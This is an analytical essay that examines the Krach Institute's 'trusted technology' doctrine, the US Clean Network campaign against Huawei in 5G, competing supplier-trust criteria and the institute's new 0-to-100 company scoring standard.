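# The Krach Institute's trust principle and its framework for trusted technology

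## What the institute means by trusted technology

The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, a policy organisation at Purdue University in Indiana, promotes "trusted technology", which roughly means technology from suppliers that answer to the rule of law and respect human rights. It advises governments and companies that buy critical technology (mobile networks, chips, cloud services, AI) to examine the supplier and the state behind it as well as the product. The idea comes from the Clean Network, the US State Department's 2020 campaign to keep the Chinese equipment maker Huawei out of 5G mobile networks. In November 2026 the institute launched a standard that scores companies on the same basis (Krach Institute, 2026).

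### The institute and its people

Keith Krach and Mung Chiang founded the institute. Krach had run the software companies Ariba and DocuSign and chaired Purdue's board of trustees before he led the Clean Network as an Under Secretary of State. Chiang was Purdue's dean of engineering and had spent a year as science adviser to the Secretary of State. The institute opened in July 2021 as the Center for Tech Diplomacy, with Chiang as founding director and Krach as chair of the advisory board, according to the Purdue Research Foundation's *Purdue Launches Nation's First Tech Tank* (2021). It took Krach's name soon afterwards and formally opened in April 2022. Michelle Giuda, a former Assistant Secretary of State, has led it since November 2022, and Krach is still chairman. The Krach Institute's *About Us* still lists Chiang on the board, but he left Purdue in July 2026 to become president of Northwestern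 University, a move Purdue University announced in *Purdue Trustees* (2026).

The institute has described its legal form in more than one way. The Krach Institute's *Training Programs* (2022), a set of slides for Purdue faculty, presents it as an initiative under the Purdue Research Foundation, which holds 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities. A press release from the same year calls the institute itself a 501(c)(3). The website now calls it "a non-profit initiative of Purdue University". The institute's funding is harder to trace. When the first director, Bonnie Glick, stepped down after about a year, she said in the institute's announcement (Krach Institute, 2022) that "we went from zero to sixty million dollars" in her time there. The announcement named no donors, and Glick did not explain whether the sum was cash, pledges or something else.

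The institute also says that it "created and leads the new discipline of Tech Diplomacy", but the field existed before the institute did. Denmark launched its TechPlomacy initiative in 2017, four years before the institute opened, and more than two dozen countries have since appointed tech diplomats (Bjola and Kornprobst, 2025). That paper, *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, uses the term for diplomacy about fast-moving technologies in which companies, international organisations and civil society groups take part alongside states. This definition doesn't favour any side, whereas the institute's stated purpose is to make sure that "technology advances freedom" and to resist authoritarian control. The institute can therefore fairly claim a particular school of tech diplomacy.

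### From the trust principle to a definition

Keith Krach's founding idea, which he calls the trust principle, is that economic and technological cooperation should rest on shared standards of trust such as transparency, reciprocity and the rule of law. Krach's *International Diplomacy* traces the idea to his first 60 bilateral meetings in government, where he asked foreign and finance ministers about their relations with China. They told him how important China was as a trading partner, then looked both ways and added, "But we don't trust them." Krach concluded that trust would be the key to defeating China's plans in 5G, and he links this to a business maxim that people buy from people they trust.

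The story does not fit the maxim very well, because those ministers were describing countries that did a lot of business with a partner they distrusted. The trust principle makes more sense as a recommendation that countries should not buy from partners they distrust, at least when the goods are critical.

In May 2022 the institute and the Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign-policy think tank, set up the Global Tech Security Commission to turn the principle into a strategy. Krach and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, co-chaired it. By the institute's count it had 38 commissioners and more than 200 experts in all, including Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the former prime ministers Tony Abbott of Australia and Taro Aso of Japan. The sponsors gave it the task of countering "techno-authoritarianism" from the start, so it was not a neutral inquiry into whether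 suppliers' politics matter. It reported in December 2024 in the Krach Institute's *The Global Tech Security Commission Report* (2024).

The Krach Institute's *The Global Trusted Tech Standard* gives the fullest definition of trusted technology, which the institute credits to the Commission. First, the technology's design, development and supply chains must be rooted in democratic principles that advance freedom and innovation. Second, adopting the technology should create "accountable, contestable, and governable interdependence among trusted partners", rather than a dependence that is unaccountable or that someone can use for coercion.

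A technology can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. A cloud company in a democracy meets the condition on origin, but it may fail the one on dependence if it ties its customers in so tightly that they can't leave or argue. Open-source software from an authoritarian country fails on origin but could pass on dependence if the buyer can read the code and run it on its own machines. The definition requires both conditions, so in principle neither example qualifies as trusted. However, the definition is circular, because it describes trusted technology as creating interdependence among "trusted partners" without specifying how a partner comes to count as trusted.

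The institute's criteria for trusted technology are in the Trusted Tech Doctrine, ten principles that the Commission wrote in 2024. Each principle states something that technology must do "to be trusted". The grouping in this table is for convenience and does not come from the Commission.

| Group | Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and rights | 1. Advance freedom | The main use serves human freedom and the common good, with a low expectation of harm |
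| | 2. Protect human rights | Equal dignity, non-discrimination, fair labour, free expression and religion |
| | 3. Respect privacy | Safeguards for personal, corporate and government data, with notice and consent |
| Law and property | 4. Rule of law | Legal recourse for people whom the technology harms |
| | 5. Intellectual property | Inventors benefit from their work and need not fear theft |
| Making and running it | 6. Human direction and control | Human oversight |
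| | 7. Transparency | Public information on data use, algorithmic decisions and governance policies |
| | 8. Scientific values | Free inquiry, honesty, replicable methods |
| Wider duties | 9. Environment | Sustainable practices and care for natural resources |
| | 10. National sovereignty | Citizens, companies and governments keep ownership of sensitive information and control of their "national destiny" |

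Very little of this concerns security in the engineer's sense, which covers whether an outsider can break in, whether the maker left a back door, and whether the updates are sound. Principle three touches on these questions, and the security-related group of criteria carries only 15 per cent of the score in the institute's scoring standard. A phone network with flawless encryption could still fail the Doctrine because its maker used forced labour, and a company could do well on most of the ten principles while shipping code with many vulnerabilities. A buyer who wants technology that is both trusted and secure therefore has to check for both. The argument for checking the supplier as well as testing the product is that a test covers the product as it arrives, while the supplier goes on updating and servicing it for years and could come under government pressure at any time.

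### The argument, premise by premise

The institute makes its most complete argument in a white paper from April 2026, which Baldoni, deGarmo and Khodorkovsky (2026) presented to Newsweek readers in *Freedom vs. Control*. Roberto Baldoni was the first head of Italy's cybersecurity agency. Janice deGarmo and Len Khodorkovsky are former State Department officials who work for the institute. The argument has three premises, some stronger than others.

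The Krach Institute's *Technology Must Advance Freedom*, a summary of the white paper, says technology "is not value-neutral" because it reflects the incentives, institutions and power structures of its builders. One example in the Commission's report is New IP, a Chinese proposal, supported by Russia, for new rules at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. According to the Commission, New IP would give governments more power to control people's internet access and track their online activity. Any country that adopted such a protocol would also acquire these means of control.

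The premise holds well for protocols but much less well for batteries or memory chips, which do the same job whoever made them. Governments are also not the only source of bad incentives. Baldoni and Khodorkovsky concede this in *The New AI Doctrine*, another Newsweek article, where they write that "private sovereignty" may replace public sovereignty if technology giants become dominant enough to define trust for themselves. The premise is therefore a reason to examine American platforms too.

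**Authoritarian states can compel their firms.** The Commission argues that a patchwork of laws lets the Chinese government order companies to engineer technologies, appropriate Western ones and assign staff to national security work, so even nominally private firms can become arms of the state. *Emerging Technologies Can Protect Democratic Freedoms*, an article by the Commission's leaders in The National Interest, goes further and states that Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE "are known to follow the orders" of the Communist Party. Much of the worry is about what such firms could do. The Commission quotes a US House committee on ZPMC, the Chinese maker of 80 per cent of the ship-to-shore cranes at American ports, which "could, if desired" serve as a Trojan horse. This is not a finding of sabotage, though the possibility may be enough to deter a buyer of infrastructure that will stand for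 decades.

But democracies also compel firms. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US technology policy think tank, describes an Australian example in *Technical and Legal Criteria for Assessing Cloud Trustworthiness*. A 2022 law allows the government to make a company install software on systems of national importance and, as a last resort, allows the country's signals intelligence agency to take control of the company. According to ITIF, no other country, including China, has emergency powers like these, and the law gives firms no clear route to a court or an independent reviewer. Britain forbids firms to publicise the data requests they receive.

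American suppliers have also faced questions about trust. After Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance in 2013, the political scientist Ron Deibert predicted that people abroad would see "the huge disadvantages of their dependence on U.S.-controlled networks", as quoted in Schneier's *Blowback from the NSA Surveillance*.

Free and authoritarian states can both compel companies, so the distinction between them has to rest on how that power is restrained. In a working democracy, a company can usually challenge an order in court, the press can expose it, and parliament can repeal the law behind it. ITIF complains that Australia lacks some of these restraints. The distinction still counts heavily against China, whose access to company data ITIF describes as potentially broad, arbitrary and opaque. But whether a country restrains this power has to be shown from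 its actual laws.

**Early control and market dominance turn into leverage.** The white paper distinguishes two routes, and *Trusted Tech and Democratic Coupling*, from the Italian news site Decode39, explains them. The "upstream" route runs through design and standards. If authoritarian governments and their firms settle how a technology works before others have an alternative, the technology will have surveillance and central control by default. The "downstream" route comes later, through dominance over infrastructure or a market segment such as cloud or telecoms. Customers who cannot do without a supplier then face the threat of disruption.

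Upstream, the evidence shows that China has tried to shape technical standards, with some success. Its 2021 five-year plan called for turning Chinese technical standards into international ones, and the Commission says China has already shaped three 6G standards at the ITU. But of these examples, only New IP bears on whether China builds surveillance into standards. The contest over standards is also still open. In 2022 the American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat a Russian candidate to become head of the ITU.

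The Commission has actual cases to support the downstream part of its argument. China restricted exports of rare earths to Japan in 2010 after Japan detained a Chinese fisherman. In 2023 it put curbs on gallium, germanium and graphite. It produces about 90 per cent of the world's gallium and 60 per cent of its germanium, and refines over 90 per cent of the graphite. These cases show a state using its market share to exert pressure. But they concern raw materials, where the remedy is a second source of supply, and transparency at Chinese mines would not have kept the exports flowing. A third case, the duties and restrictions that China put on Australian barley, coal and wine in 2020, does not fit the premise. China's leverage there came from being the customer, so checks on suppliers could not have helped Australian producers.

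US officials worry that China might "flick the switch" on connected digital services in a war, as ITIF puts it. That danger is plausible, and it differs in kind from the trade disputes.

The democracies also want leverage for themselves. The Commission lists "enormous market access power" among the opportunities of the United States and its allies, and recommends that they stifle transfers of technology to authoritarian states. A ministry in Brazil or Indonesia might read this and conclude that it should be careful about American suppliers too. The institute has to answer this concern with the second half of its definition, which accepts dependence as long as the dependent party can contest it. That answer is coherent, but American suppliers would have to do much more than be based in the United States to meet this standard.

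**So buyers should judge the supplier as well as the product.** The premises support this conclusion in a moderate form, for equipment that is critical, hard to replace and under the supplier's control after delivery. The white paper also gives a strategic reason for it. When democracies make trust a purchasing criterion, they "convert shared values into market power", which is meant to contribute to a closer union of their technology policies that the institute calls democratic coupling. Protecting a buyer and enlarging a coalition's market are different aims, though they will often lead to the same choice. When they don't, for example because a cheaper supplier from outside the coalition poses a risk the buyer can manage, the security argument gives no reason to pay more.

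### Nationality or conduct

The institute's texts differ on how far to judge a supplier by its country rather than its behaviour. The Commission's report warns against products from companies "owned by or headquartered in authoritarian states", and gives Huawei routers, DJI drones and Kaspersky software as examples. The newer scoring standard mostly assesses a supplier's conduct, with criteria on matters such as governance and transparency.

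ITIF argues that judging firms by nationality alone does little for security because data protection depends mainly on technical and physical controls. A nationality rule also implies that allies' firms are suspect, which ITIF finds contradictory among countries that trust one another with their defence, and it gives protectionists a respectable excuse. ITIF cites an estimate by the European Centre for International Political Economy that localisation and ownership rules then under discussion for European cloud services would cost EU economies between $31 billion and $659 billion a year in output within two years. The range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even the low end is a real cost.

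In place of the flag ITIF proposes two lists. The technical one covers adherence to international standards, independent audits and cloud security certificates that several countries could recognise. The legal one covers:

- whether the home country has an independent judiciary, and what limits its privacy and surveillance laws place on government access to data
- whether firms can publish how many requests for data they receive from governments
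- how far the firm is legally and operationally separate from its home government
- whether that government has joined agreements such as the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and the OECD declaration on government access to personal data
- whether the firm cooperates with the cybersecurity authorities of the countries where it works

Most of the legal list is about the supplier's home country. ITIF asks buyers to judge that country by specific facts about its law, which a government could improve on and a company could dispute, rather than by a general impression. Under this method, Australia would lose marks for its 2022 law, which would not affect a simple count of democracies.

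The institute's best reply is in the article by Baldoni and Khodorkovsky. They accept that governments are right to care about jurisdiction and resilience, but they reject national isolation in favour of "trusted interdependence", the ability to rely on partners without becoming strategically vulnerable. They add that any standard of trust must remain "open, transparent, contestable, and independently assessable". A rating that met those four conditions would answer much of ITIF's objection. It also helps the institute's case that a company's record covers only what it has done so far. A buyer also needs to know what the state could order the company to do next year, and the home country's legal system is better evidence of that than the company's good behaviour.

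TeckNexus' *Trusted Tech Alliance Launches Global Trust Framework* (2026) reports that fifteen companies, including Microsoft, Ericsson and Anthropic, formed the Trusted Tech Alliance in February 2026. The alliance aims to define verifiable practices for trustworthy technology "regardless of where solutions are developed or deployed". Baldoni and Khodorkovsky welcome it as a sign that business is moving in their direction, although its approach does not share their requirement that trusted technology have democratic roots.

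On balance, a supplier's country is a fair guide to the government's legal power over the firm and the restraints on that power, but a poor guide to how the firm treats its workers, its customers' data or the people its products are used on. A buyer can reasonably use the country to decide how closely to examine a supplier, but using it to decide whether to trust the supplier would let some bad companies through.

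### Two hard cases

Suppose a company in a democracy sells software that secretly takes over a target's phone. The company pays its taxes, the country's courts are independent, and the government licenses the exports. Some customers are police forces looking for kidnappers, and others are governments that use the software on journalists. Judged by where it is based, the company is trusted, but it would struggle to meet the Doctrine's principles. Spying on journalists violates principles one and two, and principle three requires "timely notice and consent", which a tool for secret access cannot give its target. Read strictly, principle three would rule out even a detective using the software with a warrant, because the Doctrine contains no exception for lawful surveillance.

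The principles give the right answer about the abusive sales, but the scoring standard's disqualifying conditions may miss them. Those conditions draw on sanctions lists, export-control registers, forced-labour enforcement and official attributions of cyberattacks, all of which depend on a government having acted. If the firm's own government approves of it and allied governments are its customers, it may never appear on a list. It would then avoid disqualification and lose points at most.

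The other case is a government that orders a foreign platform to block opposition news sites, claiming that what its citizens read is a matter of national sovereignty. Principle ten requires technology to respect sovereignty, but principle two protects freedom of expression. The Krach Institute's *The Trusted Technology Doctrine* gives the platform some support, because principle ten refers to accommodating "both sovereign borders and individual liberties", and the government is relying on only the first half of that phrase. The institute also clearly sympathises with the platform's side. The Commission's report criticises a code of conduct for information security that China, Russia and their partners took to the United Nations in 2011, on the ground that it favoured more government control of the internet and limits on free expression.

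The case is harder when an elected government gives a milder order, such as requiring health records to stay on servers inside the country. Principle ten seems to favour this rule because it refers to governments and citizens keeping "ownership of their sensitive information". ITIF considers such localisation misguided whoever orders it, because it improves neither privacy nor security. The Doctrine gives companies no procedure for deciding between these positions.

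The Doctrine also does not rank its principles. Its wording makes each one a necessary condition, so taken literally, a firm with a poor environmental record is as untrusted as one that helps a police state. Hardly any large manufacturer would count as trusted on that reading, and the institute does not follow it in practice, since its standard scores companies from 0 to 100. The Doctrine comes closest to a ranking in its preamble, which calls the advancement of human freedom the "ultimate and highest purpose" of technology. That phrase is enough to decide against the censor, but it does not settle the dispute over health records, where both sides can say they are defending somebody's freedom.

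## The Clean Network and the 5G record

The institute treats the Clean Network as proof that the trust principle works. In its account, Krach's team rallied countries around shared standards in 2020 and stopped Huawei from taking over 5G within months. The institute has since based much of what it proposes for other technologies on that account.

### Washington's problem in 2020

Early in 2020 Huawei's president said the company had 91 commercial 5G contracts, 47 of them in Europe. Only a handful of firms could supply a complete 5G network, and none was American. US officials had spent the previous year pressing allies to keep Huawei out, but in January Britain decided to allow Huawei into its 5G network. Politicians in both parties in Washington were alarmed. Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, warned Europeans that letting Huawei in meant choosing "autocracy over democracy".

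Thomas Donahue made the military case in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University. Purdy, Yordanov and Kler (2020), who had all worked on security at Huawei, summarise his argument in *Don't Trust Anyone* and then attack it. Donahue feared that foreign networks on which American forces depend might fail in a war if they contained Chinese equipment. He thought keeping Huawei out of a network's core (the central computers that route traffic and manage subscribers) would not be enough, because 5G blurs the line between the core and the antennas at the edge. He suggested that Washington fund an American supplier, or invest in Nokia and Ericsson or buy them outright, and conceded that this could cost tens of billions of dollars.

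### How the campaign worked

Krach's team had little legal power over foreign networks, so it started with embassies. Under the "clean path" rule, 5G traffic entering or leaving a US diplomatic building could not pass through Huawei equipment. In *Clean Network Documentary Part 1*, Krach (2021) explains that an operator with Huawei antennas would have to put an Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung antenna next to them, which would "double your cost". The extra expense would offset Huawei's low prices, which Krach's team attributed to Chinese state subsidies.

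This works only if many customers insist on the rule. An embassy is one customer in one city, and an operator could serve it from a few clean masts or give up the account. The rule also applied only to standalone 5G, which runs on its own 5G core, and hardly any operator had that in 2020. Krach admits that his team could begin only with what the State Department controlled. He was counting on other agencies and governments to follow until a critical mass of traffic needed a clean path.

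Press articles collected by the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy connect this hope with Metcalfe's law, the rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its membership because each new member can connect with all the others. Thirty countries make 435 possible pairs and sixty make 1,770, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the connections. The law describes telephone networks better than it describes a group of countries that have signed a pledge. A clean path from Tallinn to Tokyo needs clean equipment at both ends, but it is hard to see how Nauru's signature made anyone else more secure.

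Krach's better argument for size was that a large coalition would act as a "security blanket" against Chinese retaliation. Beijing can punish one country more easily than fifty. But the coalition provided little protection. Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE from its 5G network in October 2020, at the height of the campaign, and Ericsson's revenue in China fell 46 per cent the following year, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026).

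In August 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo added five lines of effort to the Clean Network. Clean Carrier aimed to keep Chinese phone companies from connecting to US networks. Clean Store aimed to remove untrusted Chinese apps from American app stores, and Clean Apps aimed to stop Huawei from offering American apps on its phones. Clean Cloud dealt with sensitive data on Chinese-run cloud services, and Clean Cable dealt with spying on undersea cables. The 5G campaign remained the part that other governments joined, and the institute bases its claim of victory on it.

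### Which suppliers count as trustworthy

The campaign also needed a test for untrusted suppliers that went beyond whether they were Chinese. The State Department asked the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, for help, and CSIS gathered 25 experts from companies and research centres in Asia, Europe and the United States. CSIS's *Criteria for Security and Trust in Telecommunications Networks and Services* (2020) lists 31 criteria in four groups.

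| Group | Number | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and governance | 10 | Does the supplier's home country have competitive elections, independent courts and a free press? Is it a security partner of the buyer? Can its government compel the company to help with intelligence work, with no appeal to a court? |
| Business practices | 7 | Can outsiders verify who owns the company? Does it follow international accounting standards and respect others' intellectual property? Does it live on hidden subsidies? |
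| Reducing the risk | 10 | Has an independent body tested the equipment and confirmed that the tested version is the one in use? Does the supplier fix flaws in reasonable time? |
| Government action | 4 | Can the buyer's government assess suppliers on technical and other grounds? Does it test its networks and avoid relying on one supplier? |

Under these cumulative criteria, a supplier is "more" or "less" trustworthy, but there is no score or pass mark, so two governments could apply them honestly and disagree. One criterion, whether the supplier comes from a security partner, also depends on the buyer. Ericsson meets it for Poland but not for Vietnam.

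Testing has a minor role. The third group of criteria applies only when a supplier has fallen short on politics or business practices and the buyer still wants to use its equipment. CSIS says these measures can then only partly reduce the risk.

CSIS says its criteria complement two earlier texts. The Prague Proposals, from a conference of about 30 governments in May 2019, advised countries to consider how much influence a foreign state could have over a supplier. The EU's 5G toolbox of January 2020 recommended that member states assess each supplier's risk and restrict high-risk ones, especially in the core network. Both were voluntary, and neither named China. They left governments to determine which suppliers were high-risk, and the CSIS criteria give them a method for doing so.

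### What a country had to do to join

The institute says the Clean Network grew to include more than 200 telecom operators and 60 countries that together account for two thirds of world GDP. The GDP figure is plausible, since the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain make up about half of the world economy. But it is a poor measure of momentum, because the share was already two thirds at 49 members and the last eleven, among them Palau and Georgia, hardly changed it.

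Countries joined the Clean Network without signing a common treaty. The timeline in the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Clean Network* shows that their commitments varied. Slovakia signed a joint declaration on 5G security, and Cyprus signed a memorandum on science and technology. Brazil became the fiftieth member through a joint statement that it "supports the principles" of the American proposal. Spain committed to the EU toolbox, which already applied to it as a member state. Declarations like these express an intention and set no penalty for a government that changes its mind.

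A country also didn't have to be a democracy, although Krach calls the Clean Network an alliance of democracies. Countries were judged on the equipment they bought. Vietnam is a one-party state, and Bahrain, whose monarch appoints the government, appears in the timeline because Washington certified two of its three operators as "totally clean".

Vietnam is the clearest test of whether the pledges held. In 2020 it committed to keeping Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks, according to Reuters' *Vietnam in Talks with Chinese Firms for 5G Network Despite 2020 Pact* (2026), and the institute's timeline lists all Vietnamese operators as clean. In April 2025 a consortium including Huawei won a $23 million contract for 5G equipment in Vietnam. ZTE won at least two more contracts for antennas, together worth over $20 million, according to tender data in The Star's *Huawei, ZTE seal 5G deals in Vietnam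 after US tariffs* (2025). By March 2026 the police-owned operator Mobifone was also in talks with Chinese firms. Reuters found a Huawei 5G base station already on a Mobifone tower in Ho Chi Minh City, close to the US Consulate General, the kind of building the clean path was meant to protect.

These are small contracts. Ericsson and Nokia have built much of Vietnam's 5G network and supply its core, and Huawei has lost several bids there. Vietnamese officials say that the Chinese equipment is cheaper and reliable. The first award came weeks after Washington announced tariffs on Vietnamese goods, though The Star notes that nobody could establish a link. American officials warned that future US investment might suffer, but they did not invoke any sanction under the 2020 pledge. A December 2025 newsletter from the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy lists an UnHerd commentary on how the deal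 "exposes limits of Western pressure on China".

Spain is a milder case. De La Feld (2026) reports in *Critical infrastructure* that it chose Huawei for fibre-optic services in the summer of 2025. Fibre is not 5G, so Spain may not have broken the literal terms of its promise, but Krach's 2020 meeting with the Spanish telecoms secretary was about the security of vital networks in general.

### Europe after the victory

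At the end of 2020 Krach said that NATO was "in sync" on 5G security. But according to the European Commission, only 13 of the 27 EU states had taken concrete measures against Huawei and ZTE by January 2026, up from 11 two years earlier. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said, "It didn't work on a voluntary basis."

Some countries do have binding rules. Sweden effectively excluded the Chinese suppliers, while France lets its authorities refuse or time-limit high-risk equipment, according to BISI's *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*. Outside the EU, Britain stopped its operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020. The institute's timeline has an entry headed "Ban of Huawei in Germany", about a law the German government was preparing in 2020, but Huawei equipment was still in roughly 60 per cent of German 5G sites in late 2024.

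The Commission proposed a binding law in January 2026. Article 110 of the draft would require mobile operators to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their networks within 36 months of the EU publishing a list of those suppliers (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). EU governments want that deadline to be more flexible. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, estimates the cost of removal at up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure (Huang, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*, 2026). Operators would have to pay for the work, so they have a reason to estimate high.

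The original draft would also have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. At the end of November 2026, the member states dropped that power for fear of Chinese economic retaliation but kept the power to ban equipment from individual companies, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. So even acting together, the 27 governments, most of them supposedly inside the Clean Network, did not feel safe enough to name China as a risk.

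Huawei is still the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment. It led the market for antennas and base stations in the first half of 2026, and the top five suppliers (Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung) held 96 per cent of that market, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group* (2026). Huawei leads because of its home market, China. TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026) reports that Ericsson was the largest vendor outside China in 2025.

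In the wider market for telecom equipment, Huawei gained share outside China in the first half of 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points. IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026) attributes this shift partly to faster growth in optical and routing equipment, so Huawei's gain doesn't mean it is winning back 5G contracts.

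The institute's press page reproduces a 2020 article claiming that Huawei's 90 or so 5G deals had "dwindled to a mere dozen outside of China". The article doesn't list the deals, and the claim is hard to believe when over half of EU governments had still not acted five years later. Huawei did lose Britain and Sweden, and it never gained the hold on Western networks that Washington feared in early 2020. That is a real setback, but the institute's phrase "decisively defeat" is wrong.

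### Trust or chips

The Clean Network was not solely responsible for Huawei's setback. Krach's plan, which he called a trifecta, combined the clean path with a new chip plant in Arizona and a rule that cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The chip rule hurt Huawei badly. Its revenue fell by 11 per cent in the last quarter of 2020, by 16.5 per cent in the next quarter and by 38 per cent in the one after that. In a 2021 article that the institute reproduces, the Wall Street Journal attributed the decline to a shortage of advanced chips and to customers who were heeding the sanctions or doubting Huawei's technical reliability. The institute itself credits the chip rule with forcing Huawei to sell a phone business.

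The chip rule also helped persuade Britain to reverse its decision in July 2020. Ministers said the new US restrictions had made Huawei's future supply too uncertain to rely on. Other members acted for their own reasons. Australia had barred Huawei from 5G in 2018, two years before the Clean Network existed, and India turned against Chinese equipment as tensions rose on its Himalayan border with China.

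The campaign still deserves some credit. The historian Hal Brands wrote in 2021 that the coalition grew as American officials "consistently drove home the dangers" of working with Huawei. No available study separates these causes, but the chip rule probably did the most damage to Huawei as a company, and national governments imposed the bans that lasted. The Clean Network let those governments act as part of a group and made their bans easier to defend politically.

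The role of export controls matters for the trust principle because they affect a company whether or not anyone trusts it. If limits on chips were the main cause of the 5G outcome, that outcome depended largely on American control of a bottleneck, and a coalition without such control shouldn't expect the same result.

### Inspecting the equipment or judging the supplier

Purdy and colleagues think the whole approach is a mistake. They argue that buyers should distrust every supplier and verify every product, whatever its origin. Networks should follow open standards, independent laboratories should test the equipment, and engineers should assume that attackers will get in and design the system to keep its vital functions running when they do. They say a country that did all this could use any vendor in any part of its network, even the core.

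They work for the company under suspicion, but several of their points are sound. Ericsson had 11,000 staff in China and made 5G equipment in Nanjing. A Chinese state enterprise owned almost half of Nokia's Chinese subsidiary and had the right to nominate the subsidiary's chief executive. So a company with its headquarters in Stockholm or Helsinki can still have China in its supply chain. They also cite two professors who told a British parliamentary committee in 2019 that 5G standards keep core and edge clearly separate, contrary to Donahue's claim.

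Their best example is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. It sold compromised machines to more than 120 governments, which trusted it largely because Switzerland was neutral. The case is a good reason not to trust a supplier because of its home country, and an even better reason to worry about who controls it. Those governments had strong reasons to inspect their machines, yet the operation ran for decades.

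The usual reply to Huawei's staff is that testing equipment on delivery cannot cover later updates. In its 2026 answer on Vietnam, the State Department said Chinese intelligence services "can legally compel" companies to grant access to customers' systems. Laboratory tests cannot show whether a company will receive such an order later. Britain had tried inspection more seriously than anyone, with a dedicated centre for examining Huawei's code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because engineers struggled to confirm that British networks were running the code they had inspected.

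Designing for a breach helps with part of this. Strong encryption can protect messages even on a hostile network, but it can't keep the network running if the supplier shuts it down, and a shutdown was Donahue's main fear. The remedy is a second network from a different supplier. Purdy and colleagues play down supplier diversity as a minor technique, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint a few pages later that bans reduce competition and resilience.

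The complaint is fair, and it doesn't come only from Huawei. The British parliament's intelligence committee warned in 2019 that having just two vendors would mean over-dependence and lower security standards. Excluding Huawei and ZTE leaves three of the five big suppliers of antennas and base stations. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, objected in 2020 that the Clean Network would help split the internet along political lines.

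China's government responded to the campaign in September 2020 with its own data security initiative, which called on companies not to install backdoors and on states not to demand data stored abroad. More recently, the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, attacked the EU's draft law for relying on "highly subjective and arbitrary" non-technical risks. The charge of subjectivity is partly fair against criteria that set no threshold for passing. But a promise not to use backdoors offers little protection unless a court can enforce it against the state, which is why CSIS put independent courts near the top of its list.

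Huawei's staff also mention an offer to license the company's 5G technology to an American firm. Depending on the terms, this could deal with the update problem better than any amount of testing, because the American firm could build and issue the updates itself. Buyers would also no longer have to trust Huawei.

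## How the Global Trusted Tech Standard scores a company

The Krach Institute wants to use the Global Trusted Tech Standard, or xGTT Standard, to give every buyer the same score for each company, from 0 to 100. Under the CSIS criteria, each government had to weigh the evidence on a supplier and reach its own verdict.

### From a label to a score

The Krach Institute (2024) announced the project on 5 December 2024, acting on a recommendation of the Global Tech Security Commission. Under the original plan, countries, companies and other organisations that met the criteria would earn a "Trusted Tech" designation, and the project would set up a certification centre to examine them. The following October, the Krach Institute (2025) renamed the pillars and promised a "lightweight" process with no new regulatory obligations. The method the institute had put online by September 2026 is quite different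 from these earlier plans.

| | December 2024 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets assessed | Countries, companies, organisations | The same | Companies |
| Pillars | Development, deployment, governance | Build, adopt, assure | Technology governance, legal and regulatory, transparency, security and responsibility |
| Result | "Trusted Tech" designation | The same | Score from 0 to 100, sorted into bands |
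| Assessor | Planned certification centre | Not stated | The institute |
| Sectors | 12 | Not stated | 15 |

The biggest change is that the standard no longer labels countries. The institute has not explained why, but grading governments would have been awkward for an organisation that recruits them. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, neither of them a democracy, were represented at its 2025 summit, according to the institute. The change also partly addresses ITIF's objection to judging suppliers by nationality.

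In October 2025 Krach urged chip executives at the SEMICON West trade fair to adopt the standard (Krach Institute, 2025), 13 months before it launched on 13 November 2026. On 24 November, *The Global Trusted Tech (xGTT) Standard* on the institute's website still described the three pillars of 2024, so a company preparing for an evaluation could find two accounts of what the institute would judge it on. Only the September version has weights and a scoring method.

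### Red lines

An evaluation starts with eight red lines, and crossing any of them disqualifies a company at once. The Krach Institute draws them from sanctions lists, export-control registers, forced-labour enforcement and official attributions of cyberattacks. Huawei would presumably fail here, since it is already subject to US export controls.

The published method does not list the eight conditions or specify which governments' records count. The second omission matters more because allies keep different lists. If a US listing is enough, Washington can disqualify any company from a standard that is supposed to be international. If several governments have to agree, very few companies will fail. Cyberattack attributions usually name a state or a hacking group, so someone at the institute also has to decide how closely a company must be tied to the attackers to fail.

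Relying on governments makes sense here because they have intelligence and legal powers that a university institute lacks, and because it prevents the institute from quietly exempting a company it likes. A Kenyan ministry without sanctions staff could find the check useful, but an American buyer would learn less from it because US law already restricts much of the same trade.

But the red lines also miss problems that governments overlook, as with the spyware maker whose own government approves of it. They also depend on the deals governments make. A government might take a company off a list in return for a trade concession, and the company would then pass without having changed anything it does.

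### Jurisdiction flags

A company that passes may still carry a jurisdiction flag, which the institute uses where allied democracies regulate the same risk differently. The flag adds a disclosure to the company's score card and never lowers the score.

One democracy may require health records to stay inside the country while another does not. A provider that stores records on foreign servers would then break the law only in the first. Taking points off would mean siding with one ally against the other, so the card lists the difference for buyers without lowering the score. This is a sensible way to handle a dispute that the Doctrine leaves open, although a buyer who looks only at the score will miss the difference.

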